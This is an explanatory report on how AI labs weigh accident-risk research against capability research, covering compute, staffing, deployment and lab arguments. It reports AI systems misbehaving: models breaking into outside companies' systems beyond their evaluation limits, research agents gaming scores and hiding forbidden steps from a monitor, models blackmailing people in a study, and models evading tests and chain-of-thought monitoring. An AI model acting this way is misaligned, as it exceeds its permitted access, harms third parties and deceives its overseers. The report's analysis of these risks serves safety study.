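# How AI labs justify and prioritise research on accident risk alongside capability research

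## What accident risk means and how a frontier lab works

Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, do safety research to lower this risk. They also do capability research, which aims to make models (the trained programs at the core of these systems) do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Both kinds of research use the same computers and the same engineers' time, so each lab has to decide how much of each to do and justify that decision.

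Five companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, including GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026. Anthropic makes Claude and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. It raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok.

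### The five problems

The usual starting point for thinking about AI accidents is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a working AI system badly. A designer has some task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for that task does damage the designer did not expect. Public discussion at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought this led to needless speculation, and they worked instead with the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

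Some accidents begin with the wrong objective. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward, the numerical score that training pushes a system to raise, for getting a room clean. It may knock over a vase to take a faster route. This is a *negative side effect*, and it happens because the objective covers only the mess and leaves out everything else in the room. The designer can deduct points for broken vases, but an office contains many other things the robot could damage. Deducting points for any change would also make the robot resist changes made by other people. *Reward hacking* is raising the score without doing the job. If the score depends on how few messes the robot sees, it can switch off its camera. If a designer rewards bleach use because good cleaning uses bleach, the robot can pour the bottle down the drain.

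In other cases the designer can recognise a good result but cannot check for it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside a stray phone. It can reliably tell rubbish from property by asking the people in the office, but they will not tolerate being asked all day, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Amodei and colleagues named this problem *scalable oversight*. Christiano and Brockman, in *Concrete AI safety problems*, OpenAI's post about the paper, described the gap between these easily obtained measures and what people care about as an important source of accident risk.

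A system can cause accidents even when its objective is correct. One that learns by trial and error may try something dangerous, such as a robot putting a wet mop into an electrical socket while working out how best to mop. Preventing this is the problem of *safe exploration*. A system may also meet conditions that its training did not include, which the paper calls *distributional shift*. A cleaning robot might ruin an office with a harsh cleaner that worked on a factory floor or, having never encountered a pet, wash one with soap. Distributional shift is dangerous because a system in unfamiliar conditions can be wrong and highly confident at once, so nobody gets a warning.

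### Accidents, misuse and structure

All five problems locate the fault at some step in the technical design. Some later readers of *Concrete Problems* doubted that this was enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five with real cases, looking for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) had already discussed a good example, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting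 the unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the case to add structural risk to the usual division of AI risk into accidents and misuse. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for instance with faked video or automated phishing. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes the situation in which people compete and make decisions. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one reading, the railways helped cause the war even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them, because their interlocking timetables forced quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

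The categories can be distinguished by whose behaviour would have to change to reduce the risk. For misuse it is the malicious user's, and for an accident it is that of the engineer, who could have been more careful or more competent. When the risk is structural, changing any one person's behaviour makes little difference. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped, but the car already had a working brake, which had been switched off. A lab's safety spending likewise achieves less than it appears to if commercial pressure leads people to switch off the safeguards it paid for.

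The word "accident" can also suggest that nobody was at fault. One reader who commented on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about existential risk, took it to mean that much of the danger lies in negligence, somewhere between accident and misuse, where nobody intends the harm but careful people would have avoided it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, commented that people do blame companies for accidents involving their products, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. If an accident is defined as unintended harm, the category includes negligence, and blame is a separate question. That definition seems better for judging labs, because excluding negligence would leave out the worst-run projects.

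### Misalignment, mistakes and loss of control

The labs' recent safety documents discuss accident risk under different names, most often misalignment. Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides accidents into mistakes and misalignment. A *mistake* is harm from a system that did not know its outputs would cause it. For example, a program running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. *Misalignment* is harm that the system causes knowingly, against the developer's intent, as when it gives a confident answer that it "knows" to be false but that passes checks. The paper uses "know" very broadly, so that even an ingrained bias from training counts.

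This division determines where research effort goes. Shah and colleagues expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes, and they left mistakes out of their plan. One of the four remedies they listed for mistakes is to make the system more capable, so a lab's ordinary product work prevents some accidents without a safety team. Misalignment is different because, on their account, a system gets harder to supervise as its abilities move beyond the supervisor's. Lab staff often use "safety research" to mean work on this narrower problem. A board member who hears that a lab is "working on accidents" would need to ask whether that means mistakes or misalignment.

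*Loss of control* is the extreme case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The report lists it under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary failures such as invented facts and faulty code. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the experts judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper and now Anthropic's chief executive, has changed his vocabulary along with the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) discusses misuse alongside the possibility that "we lose control of a model", and no longer uses the cleaning robot as an example.

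Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries in their scheme are loose. A misaligned system, for example, might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the lab. Incidents in 2026 were also hard to classify. In July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The models had got round the restrictions of an internal evaluation, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A cyberattack would normally count as misuse, but no person had set out to attack Hugging Face. In DeepMind's terms it was misalignment if the models knew that OpenAI did not want it and a mistake if they did not, which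 is hard to establish from outside. When Meta's Muse got into another company's systems, Meta attributed it to a "misconfiguration" during a security firm's test, which had given the model access to the internet. That explains how the model reached the other company but not why it broke in.

Reducing one risk can also increase another. A model that reliably does what people ask is more useful to someone who asks for something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques could in principle avoid this. A lab that counts all its safety spending as a single total will miss this tradeoff.

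### From data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a lab makes a model in stages, and notes that these overlap. Staff first collect and filter a huge amount of text, images and other material. They then pretrain the model, which means training it to predict that data. Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task.

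Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards some of the model's outputs and penalises others. The scores may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check on whether the answer is right. The cleaning robot's problems recur here. An automatic check is an easily measured stand-in for what the developer wants, as the count of visible messes was, and a model can learn to pass the check without doing the task. People also cannot read everything that a model produces.

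Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. The tests are weaker evidence than they look because models can behave differently in real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". The report also notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in the tests. After testing, engineers build the model into a product with filters and tools around it. The lab may then let its own staff use it (internal deployment) or offer it to customers, and it continues to monitor and update the model.

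Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a lab's public report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the model went through these stages. After pretraining, the company trained the model to act in line with a document it calls Claude's constitution. Staff tested snapshots from various points in training, and for some tests they used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which better shows what the model can do. Early signs of great ability worried them enough that, for the first time, they held a 24-hour alignment review before making the model available across the company, to check that it would not damage Anthropic's infrastructure. Internal use began on 24 February. Staff then found that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence.

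Anthropic delayed internal use of Mythos Preview by a day because of concerns about accidents, and kept it off general sale because of concerns about misuse. It judged the model the best-aligned it had trained, but also reported problems in its safety processes that it found only after staff had begun using the model. For this reason, internal deployment deserves more attention than it gets. An internally deployed model may already have access to a lab's code and computers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out such systems as something outsiders know especially little about.

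### Compute, staff and time

Safety researchers and capability researchers need the same resources at each of these stages. The scarcest is compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. If it comes from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also delays better services for customers. This is an economist's model, calibrated with assumed values rather than any lab's actual accounts.

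Actual accounts of how labs allocate compute are rare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists compute allocation as one of three figures that the public should be able to follow. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

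A lab can move staff more easily than it can buy chips, and these moves show how much accident-risk and capability research share a workforce. In 2026 Anthropic shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and the running of finished models. In November it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These employees would otherwise have been making Claude more capable or cheaper to run.

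In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He pointed out that the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, which makes a six-week delay significant.

Any such accounting has to separate safety research from capability research, and some work is both. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a system might learn from occasional human judgements and infer the rest. This would make oversight easier, but they said it would probably also be useful for reinforcement learning regardless of its value for safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define capability research so that legislators could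 limit it. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure, and chose to count doubtful cases as capability research because companies would have a motive to relabel their work. That motive is also a reason to be suspicious of a lab's safety budget.

### The decisions a lab has to make

A lab that researches both accident risk and capabilities needs a reason to study accidents while it builds stronger models. It has to judge whether safety research requires frontier models, and whether the results will speed up the progress that makes accidents more dangerous. Competition with other labs and the need for revenue will put pressure on whatever it concludes.

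The lab must then decide how much compute and how many people to give safety research. It must also choose which accident problems those people study, and whether they work in their own department or among the teams that train the models. Their findings will change little unless the lab waits for them before training and releasing models. Frontier safety policies, the labs' published rules on which safeguards are necessary at which level of capability, are meant to ensure that it does. Finally, the lab must decide who can enforce those rules when management would prefer not to, such as a board, a trust or an outside evaluator.

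## The reasons labs give for working on accidents while building stronger models

Labs give five main reasons for working on accidents while building stronger models. Two are reasons to study accidents: researchers can make progress on the problems now, and unreliable systems make bad products. Both would apply equally to a company that had stopped making its models stronger. The other three are reasons to keep building: somebody will build powerful AI anyway, releasing models in steps exposes failures while they are small, and AI can do much of the safety research itself. The two groups are worth judging separately because a lab can make a good case for safety research without explaining why it should train its next model.

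### The problems are ready to study

In interviews in 2016 and 2017, around the time of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei argued that work on accidents should start at once rather than wait for powerful systems. He said that some of the faults that would make a powerful system dangerous already occurred, in milder forms, in systems that researchers could experiment on. Few people were studying these faults, so he thought each additional researcher could make a large difference.

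Researchers who start early may study the wrong problems. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its statement of why it exists, Anthropic accepted that some problems might appear only once AI systems can understand their place in the world, deceive people successfully or develop strategies that people do not understand. But it argued that theorists are no better placed, because without experiments they could fixate on problems that never arise or miss large ones that do. The early start looks justified so far, since reward hacking and the difficulty of overseeing a model's work, both listed in *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2016), are still problems for the labs.

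The claim that few people do this work has held up less well, as Anthropic's staff transfers in 2026 show. Safety teams may still be too small, but a lab can no longer justify having one on the grounds that few others do.

### Unreliable systems make bad products

Customers pay for a system that does what they ask, and a misaligned system often doesn't, so alignment research should pay for itself. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using scores based on people's preferences. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it key to training early AI assistants. Safety researchers have long argued about whether something so profitable counts as safety research. Anthropic thought it did, because later safety techniques built on it. The company also hoped that profitable alignment work would encourage other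 developers to invest in more of it.

Customers pay for the part of alignment they can see. Pachocki distinguishes *goal alignment*, whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, from *value alignment*, whether it acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. He writes that goal alignment has been extremely relevant in practice, but he generally means value alignment when he talks about the long-term importance of alignment research. A customer who asks for a program can check whether it works, but not how the model would behave in a situation that has not come up. Some customers may even like a failure, such as a model that agrees with whatever they already believe.

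According to Pachocki, OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in kept to a rule against manipulating people into giving them access, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had been taught in other situations. He uses the case to illustrate a weakness of rewarding good behaviour during training, which can work very well on average and still fail in situations that the training did not cover. Because customers mostly experience average behaviour, commercial demand pays for reliability in ordinary use, and a lab needs some other motive to pay for work on the rare cases in which the worst accidents would happen. As Anthropic argues about RLHF, money spent on ordinary reliability does produce techniques that help with harder problems, but this doesn't show that a lab will pay for the remaining work those problems require.

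### Others will build it anyway

OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, contains an early version of the argument that careful people should build powerful AI. The company said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work) affected society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This reasoning assumes that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company takes part, that its dangers depend on how carefully people build it, and that those who are not at the frontier have little say in how it is built. But OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first.

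Anthropic's founders had similar reasons. In *Core views* they wrote that AI's effects might rival those of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. They feared that competition would lead companies or countries to deploy systems they could not trust. They might have preferred the change to take centuries, but thought they had to prepare for what they expected. They implied, more than stated, that others would build the technology without them. Separately, they believed that safety researchers needed access to frontier models.

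Anthropic's handling of its first model is one example of restraint by a careful developer. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic avoided pushing the public frontier forward at that point, but later joined the competition.

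Amodei stated the current version of the argument in November 2026. Many organisations can now build powerful AI, so the risk depends on the safeguards, testing and training methods each one chooses. A company that builds carefully can publish its methods, attract staff who care about them and push its competitors to follow, which he calls a race to the top. In his view, this makes the total risk lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

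Critics answer that a careful lab also speeds up the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's example draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best current safety practice is far from adequate. The argument can also be self-fulfilling, since every lab can cite the others as proof that the technology is coming, and each new lab strengthens that case. Amodei replies that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. His claim about total risk is nearly untestable because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but outsiders can check what a lab gave up and whether its rivals then did the same.

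A lab that justifies building stronger models by the influence it gains should also use that influence. Shakeel Hashim made this complaint in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, about an earlier essay in which Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two but asked lawmakers to start with transparency rules. Hashim pointed out that California had taken almost three years from the launch of ChatGPT to pass a fairly light transparency law. Amodei's November proposals meet much of this objection, because they went a good deal further and included a government power to block both releases and internal training.

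A related argument is that stronger models are needed to defend against other people's AI. Pachocki says this is the strongest reason he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, and his examples include securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents as they act. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. His most urgent example is using the best existing models to secure critical systems while there is still time, which a lab could do without training a stronger one. The case for stronger models depends on his further claim that attackers will keep improving.

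xAI and Meta have given different accounts. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. This makes safety a by-product of the capability goal, but curiosity about a creature does not imply concern for its welfare, as experiments on laboratory animals show. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be rigorous about them. He justified building it by saying it would benefit individual users.

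### Releasing models in steps

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI argued that the way to make the next AI system safe is to release the current one and learn from it, which it calls *iterative deployment*. This works if each system is similar enough to the next and if real use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which people could prepare for only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It said this was why it first held back GPT-2, an early language model. By 2025 it saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

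Some evidence suggests that real use reveals more than testing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited use of a new model by OpenAI's own staff exposed failures its tests had missed, and that the company paused access until it had better tests and safeguards. This supports letting a small, closely watched group use a model first. It gives much less support to public release, because OpenAI found these failures before releasing the model to the public. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI announced the same month, happened without any release.

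David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and criticised this approach in *The Atlantic*. He called it trial and error, and wrote that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He added that the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

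Robinson's comparison is less one-sided than it first appears, because aviation and nuclear engineering also relied on trial and error. They learned much of what they know from disasters, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out. But society survived every air crash and meltdown and could change the rules afterwards, whereas Robinson is worried about a loss of control that nobody could reverse. Iterative deployment is reasonable as long as the lab can show that people could repair the worst plausible failure of its next model. In its own post, OpenAI accepted that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and that it might have to restrict some systems to trusted users or controlled settings.

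A lab also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the post biased the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under that standard, a lab releases a model whenever its tests are inconclusive, which is most likely with new kinds of failure.

Google DeepMind's case also depends on gradual progress, but it uses this premise more cautiously. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues assumed that general ability would not jump suddenly relative to the compute and research effort going in. Researchers can then test their safety methods on each generation of models and find out where their assumptions fail, but only if the lab leaves enough time between generations. Shah and colleagues allowed that progress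 could still be fast in calendar time, because AI that speeds up AI research could fit many steps into a short period. Since powerful systems might arrive soon, they favoured methods that a lab could put into practice quickly, and they argued for preparing before there was clear evidence of dangerous capabilities.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, initially took the opposite position. It said that a safe superintelligence would be its first and only product, and that this would protect its work from commercial pressure. It planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. But in November 2025, Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually.

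### AI can do the safety research

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI argued that human researchers would be too few and too slow to align such systems alone, and that an AI about as good at research as a person would be easier to check than a superintelligence. It therefore planned to build that AI first, make sure it was trustworthy, and then use a large amount of compute to run it on the rest of the problem. If this works, progress in capabilities will provide AI researchers to work on safety. Both leaders left OpenAI in 2024, and in early 2025 the company still described using greater intelligence to align superintelligence as "not yet proven".

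Anthropic has since produced the best evidence for it. Earlier in 2026, the company reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described a broader test on ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train each failure out of a small open model.

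For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would choose a method, write a short paper about it before seeing any results, train the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results and reuse one another's code. A monitoring model checked the code first and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

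The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The scoring program combined three to five of these with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on three tests and none of it on a fourth would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. This made it hard to win by improving on one test and ignoring the others. The program also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

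On all ten failures, the agents' best method improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents' method closed 85% of the gap, while the human idea closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

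The comparison with human researchers unfairly favours the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human's idea than when they chose their own direction, which suggests that they may not need expert guidance on problems of this kind.

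Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and some hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The rate is low, but it covers only the cheating that the monitors caught. An automated safety researcher that hides what it did is a serious problem for any plan that relies on its findings.

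The choice of problems limits the result most. Chen and colleagues picked failures for which public tests already exist, so that they could use a score to tell whether a fix worked. They contrasted these with tasks such as scalable oversight, where people would have to judge the agent's work themselves and might miss its mistakes. Aligning systems smarter than people involves many tasks of the second kind, and a lab that gave them to an AI would have to trust it while its trustworthiness was still in question. They propose that people design the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find, which would free human researchers for the problems without tests. Labs can already do this with their current models, so it doesn't yet show that safety requires stronger ones.

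The same agents can also speed up capability research. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, as Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. If a lab splits the agents' work between safety and capability research in the same proportion as its human work, both accelerate and safety research does not catch up.

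### What OpenAI's chief scientist concedes

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on the same day. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His doubts are harder to dismiss than an outside critic's because he runs research at one of the companies developing AI fastest.

Besides rewarding good behaviour, labs try to build on examples of well-behaved AI in the data a model first learns from. Pachocki warns that heavy training towards very hard goals can undermine this by teaching the model to bend its well-meaning thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal. OpenAI's main way of catching such problems has been to read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or penalise that text, so that training gives the model no incentive to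 hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that reading the chain of thought is becoming less reliable because reasoning now mixes with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

He writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it, but warns that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in intelligence. He does not say outright that safety research has fallen behind. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs share minimum safety standards, and he wants governments to coordinate internationally. Yet OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human work, because he sees no other way to stay at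 the frontier. This is the argument that others will build it anyway, though he thinks everyone should go more slowly and says the research community should not collectively aim to greatly accelerate this research.

### Whether to build at all

Some people accept most of these warnings and conclude that the labs should stop. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but in his November essay he called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three grounds: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, it would stop.

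Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, answered him the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing, he thought American labs should resume as slowly as they could without losing. The aim was to prevent the most dangerous systems until people knew with high confidence how to make them safe.

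Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, even allowing for the labs' plans to automate safety research. He also thinks America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, a slowdown in one country cannot be enough, and the fear of authoritarian states becomes a reason to negotiate with them. If safety needs only a year or two more, a domestic slowdown might be enough, and a full pause would delay the benefits of AI for little gain in safety.

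In claiming that a pause is infeasible, Amodei also seems to assume that China would not join it. thezvi asks whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and on his belief that people can build it safely. According to thezvi, the essay does not explain why Amodei believes this or how Anthropic would find out if it was wrong.

Anthropic had discussed that problem in 2023 in *Core views*, which describes three possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it, and Anthropic expected its work to matter most there. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and help persuade the world not to build such systems. The company warned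 that a pessimistic case might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that, until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic case. Amodei's promise to stop therefore depends on evidence that his own company warned might come late. A board could make the promise easier to enforce by asking management to write down, before the next training run, which results would lead it to stop.

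## Whether safety research needs frontier models, and whether it speeds them up

Labs also justify training stronger models by saying that their safety researchers need them. This argument fails if the researchers could learn the same things from weaker models, or if their research speeds up capabilities so much that the danger grows faster than the protection. There is some evidence on both points, and it differs a great deal between kinds of safety research.

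### The argument from access

Anthropic made the fullest case that safety research needs frontier models in *Core views*, which called this need a major reason for the company's existence. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow, and that the most serious failures might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only in large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers who want to make future models safe need to see how their methods change with scale. Anthropic also expected that, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only large models could provide convincing evidence of the danger.

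Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models and that it was a mistake to treat safety and capabilities as separate. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise.

Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it feared that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It compromised by building frontier models but generally not publishing its capability research.

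The claim about remedies has some experimental support. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models of different sizes could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The smallest version of GPT-3, with about 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), succeeded 1% of the time. A version with 6.7 billion succeeded 8.7% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, 38.5%. A researcher with only the small models might have concluded that written feedback doesn't work.

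However, GPT-3 dates from 2020, so it was not new even then. The experiment shows that the remedy needs a model with a certain level of ability, not necessarily the newest model. That level stays the same as frontier models improve, and models as able as the original GPT-3 have long been free to download. The argument that safety research needs access to frontier models is therefore much stronger for remedies that have only just become possible than for safety research in general.

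### What researchers have learned from weaker models

RLHF, which trains models on people's preferences, is probably the most widely used alignment method. It began on Atari games and simulated robots rather than on large language models. More recently, Chen and colleagues' agents developed their fixes on a small open model. The agents ran on a strong model, but they were assisting with the research, not being studied.

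An analysis posted online in 2026 tested the argument more broadly, comparing the view that safety progress depends on capability progress with the view that the two are largely separate. The author collected 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 and had a language model judge how far each one's central result depended on frontier models. A paper that used a frontier model did not count as dependent on it if researchers could have established the result without one.

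Of the 477 scored contributions, 64.4% needed no model at all or only models behind the frontier. In another 32.9%, stronger models improved the work, but the main result also held in weaker ones. In one study, for example, frontier models blackmailed people to reach a goal, but DeepSeek-R1, which the analysis classed as below the frontier, also did so in 79% of trials of the main scenario. Only 13 contributions (2.7%) needed a frontier model, including OpenAI's work on training its reasoning model o1 to think through written safety rules before answering.

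Highly cited papers were more likely to depend on stronger models. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed frontier models and nearly half benefited from stronger ones. Dependence also varied by subject. In research on controlling and monitoring models that might work against their developers, 8.9% of contributions needed frontier models, because a model too weak to evade a monitor is a poor test of that monitor. In interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, 86.5% of papers needed no stronger model.

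The scores are rough. The author checked only ten by hand and agreed with the language model on five, although every disagreement was by a single level and none involved the frontier-dependent category. A more serious weakness is that the collection leaves out unpublished work inside the labs, which probably depends most on frontier models. Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. Even so, 2.7% is so low that safety research in general doesn't seem to need frontier models, though some important research does seem to need them.

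Anthropic's point about evidence of danger holds up best under this test, because nobody could have established Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities by studying an older model. That is a reason to test a frontier model carefully once it exists, but it is a reason to build one only if others will build similar models anyway and will not let outsiders study them.

### How human feedback went from robots to ChatGPT

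Safety researchers also worry that their work advances capabilities. They argue most about RLHF, because it started as alignment research and became part of a successful product.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues had both safety and capability motives from the start in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They worried about the gap between people's values and the objectives of trained systems, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They also noted that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly on tasks with a clear score. It is hard to write a formula for scrambling an egg well, for example, though a person can recognise a good attempt. Overcoming this limit, they wrote, would "greatly expand" the possible impact of reinforcement learning.

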